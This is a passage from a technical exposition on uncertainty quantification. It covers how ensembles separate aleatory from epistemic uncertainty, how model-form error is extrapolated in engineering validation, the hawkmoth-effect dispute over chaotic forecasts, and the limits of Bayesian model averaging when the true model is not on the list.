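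Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data from the curve sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), to which they added noise with a standard deviation of x². Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes up and down about seven times and the data have hardly any noise. Beyond that, the curve is smooth and the data are noisy. A good method should therefore estimate mainly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mainly aleatory uncertainty on the right. A deep ensemble missed the true curve in part of the left side, where it overestimated aleatory uncertainty and estimated very little epistemic uncertainty.

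In their second experiment, on variance, they drew 20 new data sets from the same process and trained 10 networks on each. The spread of these 200 networks includes the variation between data sets, which an ensemble trained on a single data set cannot show. A ten-member ensemble underestimated this spread, as did the other methods they tried, even ensembles trained on resampled data.

The 200 networks also share any bias from the type of network and its regularisation, so their spread still does not fully measure epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and looking for bias separately, using expert knowledge or labelled examples held out of training.

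*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies to this argument but concedes much of it. It proves that if a second-order distribution meets a condition called epistemic calibration, its spread cannot encode bias. It argues that users can still trust such a model locally, even if nobody can estimate epistemic uncertainty globally. This helps with a particular network only if there is evidence that the network meets the condition.

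### Testing whether the two estimates separate

Separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty is useful if the two estimates call for different actions. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that is unsure about a picture. If the object is unfamiliar, a person may be able to identify it. If something is blocking the view, the remedy is to take another picture.

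*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares 19 methods, 12 of which produce a second-order distribution that the entropy formula can split into aleatory and epistemic estimates. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods. A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates put the photographs in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

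Some correlation is legitimate, because ambiguous photographs are also underrepresented in ImageNet, so networks have fewer to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. However, they calculated that figure from the models' epistemic estimates, so it is not independent of the methods they were testing.

They also compared the methods' estimates with a proxy for the true aleatory uncertainty, the disagreement among people who had labelled the same photographs. Almost all methods had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement, although ties in the human data make a perfect correlation impossible.

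De Jong and colleagues reject correlation between the aleatory and epistemic estimates as a test, since good estimates of two correlated quantities must also be correlated. Instead, they changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment they varied the amount of training data from 1 to 100 percent of the total, which should affect only the epistemic estimate. In the other they shuffled between none and all of the labels, which should affect only the aleatory estimate. They used the loss of accuracy to measure how much uncertainty each change added.

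In a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate closely followed the shortage of data and had a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise. The aleatory estimate followed label noise almost perfectly, but it also had an absolute correlation of 0.947 with the shortage of data. On four smaller data sets, no method consistently separated the two estimates.

De Jong and colleagues found much worse separation in networks they had first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. Both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9. Pretraining may explain part of the conflict with the results of Mucsányi and colleagues, who also started from pretrained networks.

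The ImageNet result is the best evidence that an epistemic estimate can be separate from label noise. But de Jong and colleagues measured averages over whole data sets, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct split for a single picture. Someone deciding whether to ask an expert about a picture or take a new one needs the split to be right for the picture they have.

Bickford Smith and colleagues regard the average entropy of the models as an estimate of how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data, and this estimate can be wrong. In the first row of the table, it is 0.47 bits. If half of all photographs like this one show cats, 1 bit will remain, and if none do, no uncertainty will remain. The researchers tested the estimate on very simple models that are certain to find the truth eventually. It could be far off with few observations, and it improved as their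 number grew from 1 to 1,000.

Kendall and Gal expected unfamiliar inputs to raise only the epistemic estimate. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the aleatory estimate is unreliable for such inputs and that the two estimates influence each other during training.

### What the measures are good for

A measure may be useful for a task even if it does not separate chance from ignorance. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, defend the measures for this reason and recommend a different one for each of three tasks. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses the same three tasks as tests.

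In selective prediction, a classifier abstains on the inputs where it is most uncertain. Hofman and colleagues prove that it should rank inputs by expected loss, which in practice means by total uncertainty computed with the task's loss function. The ranking does not depend on how that total splits into aleatory and epistemic parts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly remark that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to make a decision anyway.

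Experiments support using uncertainty measures to decide when to abstain. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, an ordinary network labelled 78.5 percent of the ImageNet photographs correctly. When the methods could abstain, all but one had an accuracy above 91 percent on the remaining photographs, averaged over all levels of abstention. But few did better than the ordinary network ranking photographs by its own probabilities, so the benefit of abstaining is a weak argument for ensembles.

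On ImageNet, uncertainty estimates still distinguished right answers from wrong ones even when the photographs were so corrupted that accuracy fell below 25 percent. On CIFAR-10, the estimates became worse at this as accuracy fell.

The evidence that uncertainty measures can flag unfamiliar data is more qualified. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then also tested them on images from three other collections. When a familiar and an unfamiliar image were paired at random, mutual information was higher for the unfamiliar one 83 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They caution that such results depend on the kind of unfamiliar data used in the test.

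Mucsányi and colleagues found the same dependence when they used corrupted ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar data. The best method measured distance from the training data, but the researchers had tuned it on the same corruptions at the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. For methods with a second-order distribution, disagreement was often not the best signal.

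The third task is active learning, in which researchers request new labels only for the examples they expect to learn most from. Suppose two models give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95. Their mutual information is 0.14 bits, but both choose the same label, so learning the true label may not change any prediction. Hofman and colleagues therefore used a measure that is zero whenever the models agree on the most likely label. In their tests on handwritten digits and medical images, active learning with this measure reached good accuracy with the fewest labels.

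Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing data by mutual information also works better than choosing by total entropy, even when mutual information was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest that mutual information better predicts how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the weights, which matters more when researchers collect labels a few at a time. Of the three uses, active learning gives the strongest reason to separate disagreement from total uncertainty.

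Confident mistakes like the one in the third row of the table cause problems in all three uses. A classifier that abstains when uncertain will still make a prediction, and a filter for unfamiliar data will let the input through. A researcher who requests labels for inputs on which models disagree will not request one for this input. To find such mistakes, someone has to label inputs chosen another way, for example at random.

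### Structural error in scientific models

Scientists and engineers also use learned models to predict physical systems, either alone or inside a conventional simulation. Jakeman and colleagues, in their recommendations for such models, list the familiar uncertainties about inputs, parameters, numerical solution and model structure, and add two that come from training. Sampling error arises because the training data are finite, and optimisation error arises because training may stop at a solution that is only locally best. They warn that reporting just one of these errors, such as the one a Gaussian process calculates, is usually not enough.

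Structural error is the hardest to include, because it is hard to describe with parameters that can be sampled. Validation assesses it only partly, because experiments rarely cover all the conditions in which the model will be used. Jakeman and colleagues see progress for hybrid models, which combine reliable physical equations with a less reliable component. They judge that reliable methods for purely learned models still require significant research.

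One example is a network that predicts a glacier's speed from the thickness of the ice and its friction with the ground. It is trained on simulations that use the simplified shallow-shelf equations. An ensemble of such networks could give identical predictions and match every new simulation, yet still reproduce the error in those equations. An environment model for a safety proof could have the same fault if it were trained on a simulator.

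## Predicting beyond the conditions that were tested

Comparing a model with reality can reveal a simulator's errors, which comparing the model with the simulator cannot, but only under the conditions tested. The *validation domain* is the set of conditions under which people have compared a model with measurements, and the *application domain* is the set of conditions for which they want predictions. For a braking model, the validation domain might be dry, level asphalt at 30 to 60 miles per hour, and the application domain might be every road in the country in every season. The two domains rarely coincide because people mostly need models for conditions they haven't measured.

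Roy and Oberkampf use "prediction" only for conditions without experimental data, and warn that an analyst who extrapolates to such conditions cannot assess the model's accuracy there. The analyst can still measure the model's error inside the validation domain and estimate how large it might be outside.

### A hypersonic wind tunnel

Roy and Oberkampf demonstrate this with a wind tunnel designed to accelerate air to eight times the speed of sound. Hot air starts almost at rest in a chamber, passes through a throat with a radius of 1 centimetre and expands into the test section, cooling as it speeds up. Below 80 kelvin it can condense, which spoils the flow and can damage the objects under test. The requirement is 95 percent confidence that air enters the test section at 80 K or above. A single run of the simulation gives 85.3 K, which is 5.3 K above the limit.

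In Roy and Oberkampf's example, the tunnel is to run at a chamber pressure of 20 megapascals, but the validation data are for hypothetical tests at 7, 10 and 12. Roy and Oberkampf created these data by adding an assumed bias and random errors to their own model's results. The example therefore shows how the method works, but it is not evidence that the method gives correct answers.

The analysis has five steps:

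1. **Describe the inputs.** The temperature in the chamber varies from run to run, with a mean of 1,200 K and a standard deviation of 40 K. The effective radius of the test section is an interval, for the same reason as in Roy and Balch's nozzle: it is 0.14 metres if the layer of air along the wall is laminar (smooth) and 0.13 metres if it is turbulent.
2. **Run the model.** Nested sampling, with ten radii and 100 chamber temperatures for each, gives a p-box for the temperature in the test section.
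3. **Estimate the numerical error.** Grids of 128, 256 and 512 cells give 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 K. The change shrinks about fourfold each time, which points to a limit of 85.998 K. The analysis uses the coarsest grid, which is 0.69 K below that limit. A safety factor of 1.25 turns this into an uncertainty of 0.86 K.
4. **Measure the mismatch with the data.** The analyst plots the model's results and the measurements as two cumulative distributions and takes the area between them, which is in kelvin. The mismatch is 3.1 K at 7 megapascals, 2.89 K at 10 and 2.8 K at 12.
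5. **Extrapolate the mismatch.** A straight line through these three values gives 2.30 K at 20 megapascals, with a 95 percent prediction interval of ±0.97 K. Roy and Oberkampf take the upper end, 3.27 K, as the model-form uncertainty.

They then widen the p-box by 3.27 K and 0.86 K on each side. They conclude that the probability of a temperature below 80 K lies between 0 and 0.25, so the tunnel does not meet its requirement, and they recommend a higher chamber temperature.

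### What the model-form term does

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much each term contributes. For a fixed radius, the temperature in the test section is proportional to the temperature in the chamber, so its standard deviation is 85.3 × 40/1,200 = 2.84 K. The larger radius gives the colder air and is the worst case. If the distribution is normal, the results for that radius are as follows:

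| Uncertainty included | Mean at the cold edge | Probability below 80 K |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 85.3 K | 3% |
| Inputs and numerical error | 84.4 K | 6% |
| Inputs, numerical error and model form | 81.2 K | 34% |

An analyst who considered only the inputs would approve the tunnel, because even the worst case has a 97 percent chance of staying above 80 K. The numerical term raises the worst-case probability of falling below 80 K from 3 to 6 percent, just past the limit, but a finer grid would remove most of that term with little extra computation. The model-form term then raises the probability to 34 percent.

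The paper's 25 percent comes from curves with 100 samples each. If the true probability were 34 percent, an estimate from 100 samples would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance might explain the gap between the two figures. Both are far above the permitted 5 percent. By the same rough calculation, the chamber would have to be about 50 K hotter for the worst case to pass.

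The area between two curves has no sign, so it does not record whether the model is too warm or too cold. The ten invented measurements at 10 megapascals average 82.4 K, about 2.9 K below the model's result, so the model is too warm, which is the dangerous direction. An analyst could subtract the difference. Roy and Oberkampf prefer to widen the prediction on both sides without shifting it, so that decision-makers can see how poorly the model matched the measurements. The choice doesn't affect the conclusion here, because subtracting 2.9 K and ignoring every other correction still leaves a probability of about 20 percent.

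When Roy and Oberkampf tested their approach on a few cases, they found that model form was a dominant contributor to the total uncertainty, even for relatively accurate models. This agrees with what Sargsyan and colleagues wrote about models of complex physical systems.

### Three points and a straight line

The figure of 3.27 K depends on the extrapolation in the last step, which is much weaker than its two decimal places suggest. The fitted line is

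mismatch = 3.518 − 0.0608 × pressure

A line has two parameters, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. The points happen to lie very close to the line, with a residual standard deviation of 0.024 K. The statistical formula multiplies this by 12.71 because there are so few data, and by another 3.1 mainly because 20 megapascals is so far from the tested pressures.

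Small changes in the data therefore have a large effect. If the middle mismatch had been 2.80 K instead of 2.89, the same formula would have given a model-form uncertainty of 6.1 K. If it had been 2.92 K, the three points would have lain exactly on a line, and the formula would have given 2.32 K with no margin.

Each mismatch is also uncertain by far more than 0.024 K. The ten measurements at 10 megapascals have a standard deviation of 2.2 K, so the standard error of their average is about 0.7 K. If the other two tests are similar, the close fit is luck, and three such tests cannot show whether the mismatch rises or falls with pressure.

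The fitted line nevertheless falls, which implies that the model gets better as the pressure moves away from the data. The line reaches zero error at 58 megapascals, and beyond that the method replaces its negative values with zero. A horizontal line, which assumes constant error, would give an uncertainty of 3.7 K instead of 3.27 K. Roy and Oberkampf say that they chose a straight line only for illustration and that other data might require a different curve, but three points are too few to determine which curve is right at 20 megapascals.

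The physics may also change between the tests and the application. Roy and Oberkampf chose low pressures for the tests so they could safely assume a laminar layer along the wall. At 20 megapascals, the layer may be turbulent. The interval for the radius allows for the different thickness of a turbulent layer, but nobody has measured how well the rest of the model works with one. In the model, turbulence makes the test section warmer, at about 91 K, so the laminar case carries the greater risk of condensation. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model has not been tested under these conditions.

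The prediction interval describes how far a new mismatch might fall from the line if the line continues and the scatter stays the same, so it can't account for such a change.

### Other kinds of distance

When the tests and the application differ only in pressure, it is easy to see that 20 is far from 12. Often the distance between them is harder to measure. Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that their method does not address two such cases. In the first, the experiments measure some of the system's outputs but not the one that matters. In the second, most of the data come from systems only distantly related to the one of interest, such as its separate parts.

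The first case comes from a challenge set by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government engineering laboratory, about a fictional company with 450 storage tanks. Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, including Roy and Oberkampf, took it up in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (2016). They had data from only six of the tanks. Nobody had measured the stress in the walls, which determines whether a tank fails. The strength of the metal had been measured at ten places on a single tank, and the model left out the tanks' rounded ends. The team used a modified version of the area measure to calculate the mismatch between the model and the data, then extrapolated it to untested conditions. They estimated a failure probability of up to 0.0034 and judged the tanks unsafe.

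Choudhary and colleagues accept that their approach gives wider uncertainties than usual, sometimes much wider. They warn that calibration often causes problems outside the range of the data. For example, the best-fitting line for Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's simple machine was too high at an effort of 6.

The method of Kennedy and O'Hagan extrapolates the discrepancy with a Gaussian process instead of a fitted line. If the process is centred on zero, the average correction fades to zero far from the data, and the uncertainty grows to the level the analyst specified at the start. For the wind tunnel, this would avoid claiming that the model improves steadily with pressure, but the width of the uncertainty range at 20 megapascals would depend largely on the analyst's initial choice.

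### A test on a different car

The wind tunnel and tank examples don't show whether an extrapolated error is right. *On the Statistical Formalism of Uncertainty Quantification* (Berger and Smith, 2019) describes a case where real measurements were available to check. The article came out of a long argument between James Berger, a statistician who generally supports Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach, and Leonard Smith, a statistician who doubts that it can give useful probabilities for systems such as the climate.

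In a 2007 study of the forces on a car's suspension, engineers drove a test car seven times over a road with two potholes. They also ran a computer model 65 times, varying seven characteristics of the suspension and two unknown damping parameters. The analysts estimated the discrepancy between the model and the car at each moment. They then had to predict the forces on another vehicle with very different characteristics. They could run the model for the new vehicle, but did not see its road measurements until after they had made their predictions.

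The result was mixed. At the first pothole, where the force peaked just before eight seconds, the model alone was far off, but adding the discrepancy learned from the first car made the prediction correct. Just after ten seconds, the real force dipped. The corrected prediction missed this dip entirely, and the measurements fell outside its 90 percent bounds. No earlier road test or model run had contained such a dip.

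The success is evidence that a discrepancy can carry over from one system to another, presumably because the models of the two vehicles were missing some of the same physics. But the prediction failed where the new vehicle did something new, and nothing in the bounds indicated that it would. Berger and Smith add that the suspension is almost trivial compared with a system like the climate, and that the analysts had fairly precise prior knowledge of the unknown inputs. With less prior knowledge, the discrepancy would have been much harder to determine, for the same reason that the simple machine's efficiency was unidentifiable. They consider it "not at all obvious" that a discrepancy function extrapolates.

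### Small errors in a chaotic system

A forecast can also go beyond the tested conditions by extending further into the future. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome (the butterfly effect). Forecasters therefore run the model from many slightly different starting states and treat the spread of results as a probability forecast. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this method fails if the model's equations are even slightly wrong.

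Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let x be the density of fish as a fraction of the maximum the pond can hold. The forecaster's model for the next generation is the *logistic map*, a standard example of chaos:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

The true rule has an extra term. With the values that Frigg and colleagues use, it simplifies to

next x = 4x(1 − x) − 0.08x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)²

The extra term never exceeds 0.005, so the two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph. The table, calculated here for illustration, shows the densities each rule produces from a starting density of 0.3.

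| Generation | Forecaster's model | True density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The logistic map doubles a small error in each generation on average, and the missing term adds a new error every time. The model's predictions are still very good after four generations but useless after ten.

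Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting densities, all consistent with one imprecise measurement, and sorted the results into 32 bins. The forecast and the true distribution overlapped well after two and four generations. After eight, they did not overlap at all, so the forecaster was nearly certain of outcomes that would not happen. Frigg and colleagues repeated this from 2,048 random starting points. After eight generations, the forecast agreed with the true distribution in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half it was about as bad as in the first example.

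Even the four-generation forecast was dangerous to rely on. The researchers imagined a casino that takes bets on the density four generations ahead and sets its odds from the model's probabilities. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.01, the casino pays 100 pounds for every pound staked. If the true probability is 0.03, it pays out an average of three pounds per pound staked. Nine gamblers, with no information that the casino lacked, each started with 1,000 pounds and repeatedly bet a tenth of their money on outcomes in a fixed range of probabilities, such as between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven had multiplied their money at least tenfold and two were bankrupt. The simulation was repeated 2,048 times with casinos that each started with a million pounds, and every casino went bankrupt within 40 rounds.

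Frigg and colleagues suggest that the casino pay out less on unlikely outcomes by setting its odds as if no outcome had a probability below some minimum. With a minimum of 0.05, only two gamblers won, and with a minimum of 0.2, none did. The casino's numbers are then no longer probabilities. With a minimum of 0.2, for example, an outcome with a calculated probability of 0.95 keeps that number while its opposite is raised from 0.05 to 0.2, so the two add up to 1.15. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the minimum, and here the researchers could try several values because they knew the true rule.

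### When better measurements make the forecast worse

In this example, measuring the starting density more precisely can make the forecast range narrower but wrong. Suppose the true starting density is again 0.3. A forecaster who knows it to within 0.001 calculates that the density after eight generations will be between 0.19 and 0.72, which includes the true value of 0.345. A forecaster who knows it to within 0.0001 calculates a range of 0.42 to 0.48, which excludes the true value. Similarly, extra data made the estimate of the simple machine's efficiency more precise but no more accurate.

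A small error in a model's equations can stay hidden as long as its effect is smaller than the spread of starting states. Better measurements narrow that spread, and the forecast fails once the error stands out. Whether a small error matters therefore depends on whether its effect is larger than the spread for a given model and forecast period.

### The dispute over the hawkmoth effect

Frigg and colleagues make the much broader claim that "the slightest" structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to produce probabilities that are good enough for decisions. They call this the *hawkmoth effect*, a term coined by Erica Thompson, because hawkmoths are better camouflaged than butterflies. In their view, anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction has to argue that the model is free of the problem.

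Frigg and colleagues generalise from the fish pond by appealing to *structural stability*. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if sufficiently small changes to its equations change its trajectories only a little. In two dimensions, nearly all systems have this property, in a certain mathematical sense, but Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this is not true in general. Frigg and colleagues infer that forecasts from slightly wrong models will usually drift away from the truth, but they call this a plausibility argument and say they know of no rigorous proof.

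*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) rejects the inference from a lack of structural stability to poor prediction. Lacking structural stability is a weaker condition than the butterfly effect. The butterfly effect means that almost all nearby starting states quickly lead to very different outcomes. A system lacks structural stability if, however small the permitted change to it, at least one changed system behaves differently, even if the difference is tiny. A model with a small error could therefore lack structural stability and still predict almost perfectly for a very long time. The paper gives the solar system as an example of a structurally unstable system that is easy to predict.

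They also point out that the usual definition does not apply to the logistic map. It covers only maps that can be run backwards, and the logistic map cannot be, because densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. Without that requirement, even a rule that always gives the same number would count as unstable, although it is neither chaotic nor hard to predict.

These objections defeat the general argument. Smale's result is about whether stable systems can approximate other systems, and it doesn't give the size or probability of a forecast error. Without it, the only support left for a universal hawkmoth effect is the fish pond example.

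Their criticism of the fish pond itself is less convincing. Nabergall and colleagues prove that almost any function, multiplied by a small enough number, can be added to a model without changing its next step by more than a chosen small amount. Some "nearby" models will therefore always go badly astray, and the critics see no reason to think that the extra term in the fish pond resembles the errors scientists actually make. But the divergence does not depend on that term. Replacing the 4 in the logistic map with 3.98 also changes the next step by at most 0.005. Starting from 0.3, that rule gives 0.29 after eight generations, even further from the model's 0.448 than the original true value. In a system that doubles errors, most small mistakes will grow. The fish pond example leaves open whether models of real systems amplify their errors as the logistic map does.

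Nabergall and colleagues report that modellers usually see no large effect when they make small changes to climate models, such as retuning a parameter. They concede that there are exceptions, such as the forecasts of Hurricane Sandy. Seven to ten days ahead, a leading European weather model predicted the landfall near New York very accurately, while a leading American model predicted that the storm would head out to sea. The differences between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting state. Nabergall and colleagues also accept that structural error is the dominant source of growing error in weather forecasts, citing how much forecasts have improved through better models. They conclude that scientists have to examine the evidence case by case.

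Another reply, which Nabergall and colleagues mention in an earlier version of their paper, came from Winsberg and Goodwin in 2015. They argued that climate projections concern long-run averages under given conditions, such as a certain amount of greenhouse gas, and are not meant to depend on today's weather. The fish pond offers some support for this, since the forecast and the true distribution looked similar again after 16 and 32 generations because both had spread out towards the long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues answer that similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns, and that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern because the conditions keep changing.

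Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors fail. However, they now claim only that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to give useful probabilities. This is more cautious than the 2014 claim about nonlinear models in general, and the size of the resulting errors still has to be determined for each model.

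### Forecasts that people can check

Experience can answer that question for some forecasts. Berger and Smith distinguish between "weather-like" and "climate-like" tasks. In a weather-like task, people make similar forecasts repeatedly, keep an archive of forecasts and outcomes, and soon learn how the latest forecast turned out. In a climate-like task, the archive is practically empty, the decision is made once, and the model will be obsolete before the outcome is known. The distinction also applies outside geophysics. Quality control in a factory with 128 identical machines is weather-like, and the design of a new high-speed railway is climate-like.

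A weather service does not have to prove that its equations are structurally stable, because it can compare its forecasts with the weather that followed. Fifteen days before a storm struck north-western Europe on 28 October 2013, forecast models gave a hint of it, and three days before, virtually every simulation showed it. If storms follow only half of the forecasts that give them a probability of 80 percent, forecasters will see this in the archive and can correct the next forecast, whatever the cause of the error.

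Nobody can do the same for the temperature of the hottest day in 2094. Berger and Smith use this example, and consider it implausible that today's models can predict such a detail or be used to quantify the uncertainty about it. The wind tunnel is an intermediate case. Its prediction for 20 megapascals is like the climate prediction until somebody runs the tunnel at that pressure, and a few runs there would be more informative than any line fitted to the tests at 7, 10 and 12 megapascals.

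## When the right model is not on the list

An analyst who cannot run the wind tunnel at 20 megapascals, and doubts that a straight line is the right form for the model, can use several models and give more weight to those that agree better with the evidence. The standard method, *Bayesian model averaging*, works well if one of the models is right, but if none is, the weights can still favor one model just as strongly.

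### Averaging over several models

Suppose that the list contains the models M₁ to M_K, and that y is the quantity to predict. The averaged prediction is

p(y | data) = Σ p(y | M_k, data) × p(M_k | data)

Each model makes its own prediction, and its weight is the probability that it is the right one. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

p(M_k | data) = p(data | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ_j p(data | M_j) p(M_j)

Here p(M_k) is the prior probability of model M_k. The likelihood p(data | M_k) is the probability of the observed data under that model, averaged over its parameters.

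Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, recommended this method over the common practice of searching the data for the best-fitting structure and then treating it as if it had been known all along. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed. The forecast launch temperature was 31 °F, but no shuttle had flown below 53 °F. Draper fitted six models to the records of the 23 earlier flights to estimate the probability that a joint's main O-ring would erode at 31 °F. He gave all six the same prior probability.

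| Model | Mean probability of erosion at 31 °F | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 0.97 | 0.282 |
| Temperature, logistic curve | 0.90 | 0.286 |
| Temperature, probit curve | 0.85 | 0.300 |
| Logistic, with test pressure added | 0.88 | 0.064 |
| Logistic, with squared temperature added | 0.54 | 0.063 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The first five models fit the earlier flights almost equally well and give practically the same curve over the temperatures flown, but they diverge at 31 °F. An earlier analysis had used only the logistic curve and found a 90 percent range of 0.5 to 1 for the probability of erosion. Averaging over the models widened that range to between 0.33 and 1. The data also nearly ruled out the view, favoured by some people involved in the launch decision, that temperature made no difference.

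In Draper's other example, a Stanford University working group in 1980 compared oil price forecasts from ten economic models under twelve scenarios. For the group's "reference" scenario, the ten forecasts for 1986 averaged about 39 dollars a barrel, with a 90 percent range of 27 to 51. The actual price was about 13 dollars. Averaging ten models gave little protection against this error because all ten forecasts assumed the same scenario.

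Draper then averaged over all twelve scenarios and added an allowance for forecast error. The 1st percentile fell to 14 dollars and the 99th rose to 187. This was a great improvement, but the actual price was still just outside the range. Draper chose the scenario probabilities after the event, though he reports that other choices led to similar conclusions. The group had considered a scenario rather like what happened but had mostly ignored it.

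### Weights that add up to one

The weights in the shuttle table add up to 1, as they would for any six models, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is the sum over the listed models. The method therefore divides all the probability among those models, whether or not the right one is on the list.

Suppose cars on the 6 percent downgrade need an average of 586 feet to stop, and individual distances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 32 feet. The list contains two models, both for level roads. Model A predicts an average of 522 feet. Model B uses a slightly shorter reaction time and predicts 520.4 feet. Both have the correct standard deviation, and they start with equal probabilities.

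For each car, the natural logarithm of the likelihood is higher under A than under B by 0.1 on average. After 100 independent cars the difference is about 10, so the odds in favour of A are

e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 to 1

Model A now has a probability of 99.995 percent, even though its prediction is 64 feet too short. The averaged prediction is practically the same as A's. It gives a probability of about 2 percent that a car needs more than 586 feet, but half of the cars do. If the list had included a model with the slope term, that model would have gained the same 22,000 to 1 advantage over A after about five cars.

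Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (journal version 2013), give the general rule. After n observations, the probability of a model is roughly proportional to

prior probability × exp(−n(d − d*))

where d measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution, per observation, and d* is the smallest such distance on the list. The exponent contains only the difference between d and d*. It is the same whether the best model is nearly perfect or hopeless.

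Even when none of the models is true, an average of K equally weighted models is guaranteed to give the data at least 1/K of the probability that the best model gives them. For A and B, this means the natural log of the average's probability is at most 0.69 below that of the better model. After 100 cars, however, A's own log probability is about 200 below that of the true distribution.

### Complete and incomplete lists

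The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced names for these situations in 1994. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define them as follows:

- **M-closed:** the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which one it is.
- **M-complete:** the true model exists but is not on the list, because it is too hard to compute with or to explain.
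- **M-open:** the true model is not on the list, and nobody can write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

Despite its name, an M-complete list does not include the right model. Glaciologists who know the full equations for ice but use only simplified ones are roughly in this position. An engineer who has not thought of slopes is in the M-open position. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not fully agree on the definitions of M-complete and M-open.

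Model averaging is meant for the M-closed case, and *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that the usual software assumes that case by default. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) considers the M-open case more realistic for economics.

The meaning of a prior probability is debatable when everyone knows the model is false. *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (2010) holds that such a probability makes no sense outside the M-closed case, but Gelman and Shalizi accept these probabilities as tools for prediction if nobody takes them too seriously. The numbers can also be read correctly as conditional probabilities. If either A or B is right, the probability that A is right is 99.995 percent.

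Yao and colleagues recommend choosing the weights by *stacking* instead. The analyst leaves out each measurement in turn, predicts it from the others, and picks the weights that give the best combined predictions. Suppose 60 percent of cars stop in about 500 feet and 40 percent in about 600, and one model describes each group. With enough data, Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on the first model, whereas stacking approaches the correct split of 60 to 40. Stacking cannot help on the hill, because every mixture of 522 and 520.4 feet is at least 64 feet too short.

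### The catch-all hypothesis

An analyst can complete any list of models by adding the entry "some other model is right", which philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*. The analyst can give it a prior probability, say 0.2, but updating that probability with Bayes' rule requires a likelihood. The catch-all has none because it doesn't predict any particular stopping distance.

The analyst could invent a distribution for the catch-all, for example by assuming that every stopping distance between 0 and 800 feet is equally probable, independently for each car. If the 100 measurements have the true average and spread, the evidence then favours the catch-all over A by about 500 million to 1. If the range is 0 to 1,200 feet instead, it favours A by about 800 million to 1. The result depends on the choice of range, and nothing in the problem determines which range is right.

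Gelman and Shalizi reject the catch-all for a similar reason. They argue that even if somebody could calculate its likelihood, including it would generally change the other probabilities substantially. The odds between A and B would not change, since they depend only on those two likelihoods, but the catch-all makes it impossible to know how probable A is in absolute terms.

Draper reaches the same conclusion from practice. He asks how much probability forecasters several years before the 1973 oil embargo should have set aside for something like it, and where they should have put that probability. He thinks this problem "has no solution". He quotes the statistician George Barnard, who advised people to decide as if they had covered all the possibilities, but to stay open to later evidence that they had not.

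### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The catch-all matters if scientists' lists often omit the truth, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that they have. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported equally well a theory that nobody had yet conceived and that later scientists adopted. Stanford calls such theories *unconceived alternatives* and infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

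Stanford's argument is mainly about fundamental theories, so it does not show that an engineer's list of braking models is incomplete. Draper mentions an example closer to engineering, in which physicists adopted a new value for the speed of light about every 20 years, each inconsistent with the uncertainty range of the one before. Their error model allowed for random scatter, but not for a bias shared by all the measurements in an experiment. Gelman and Shalizi report the same problem in social science, where there are always models they had not thought of, however many they consider. An analyst can also omit something that other people know about, such as the slope of a road, by never asking the road designers.

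### Checking a model without a rival

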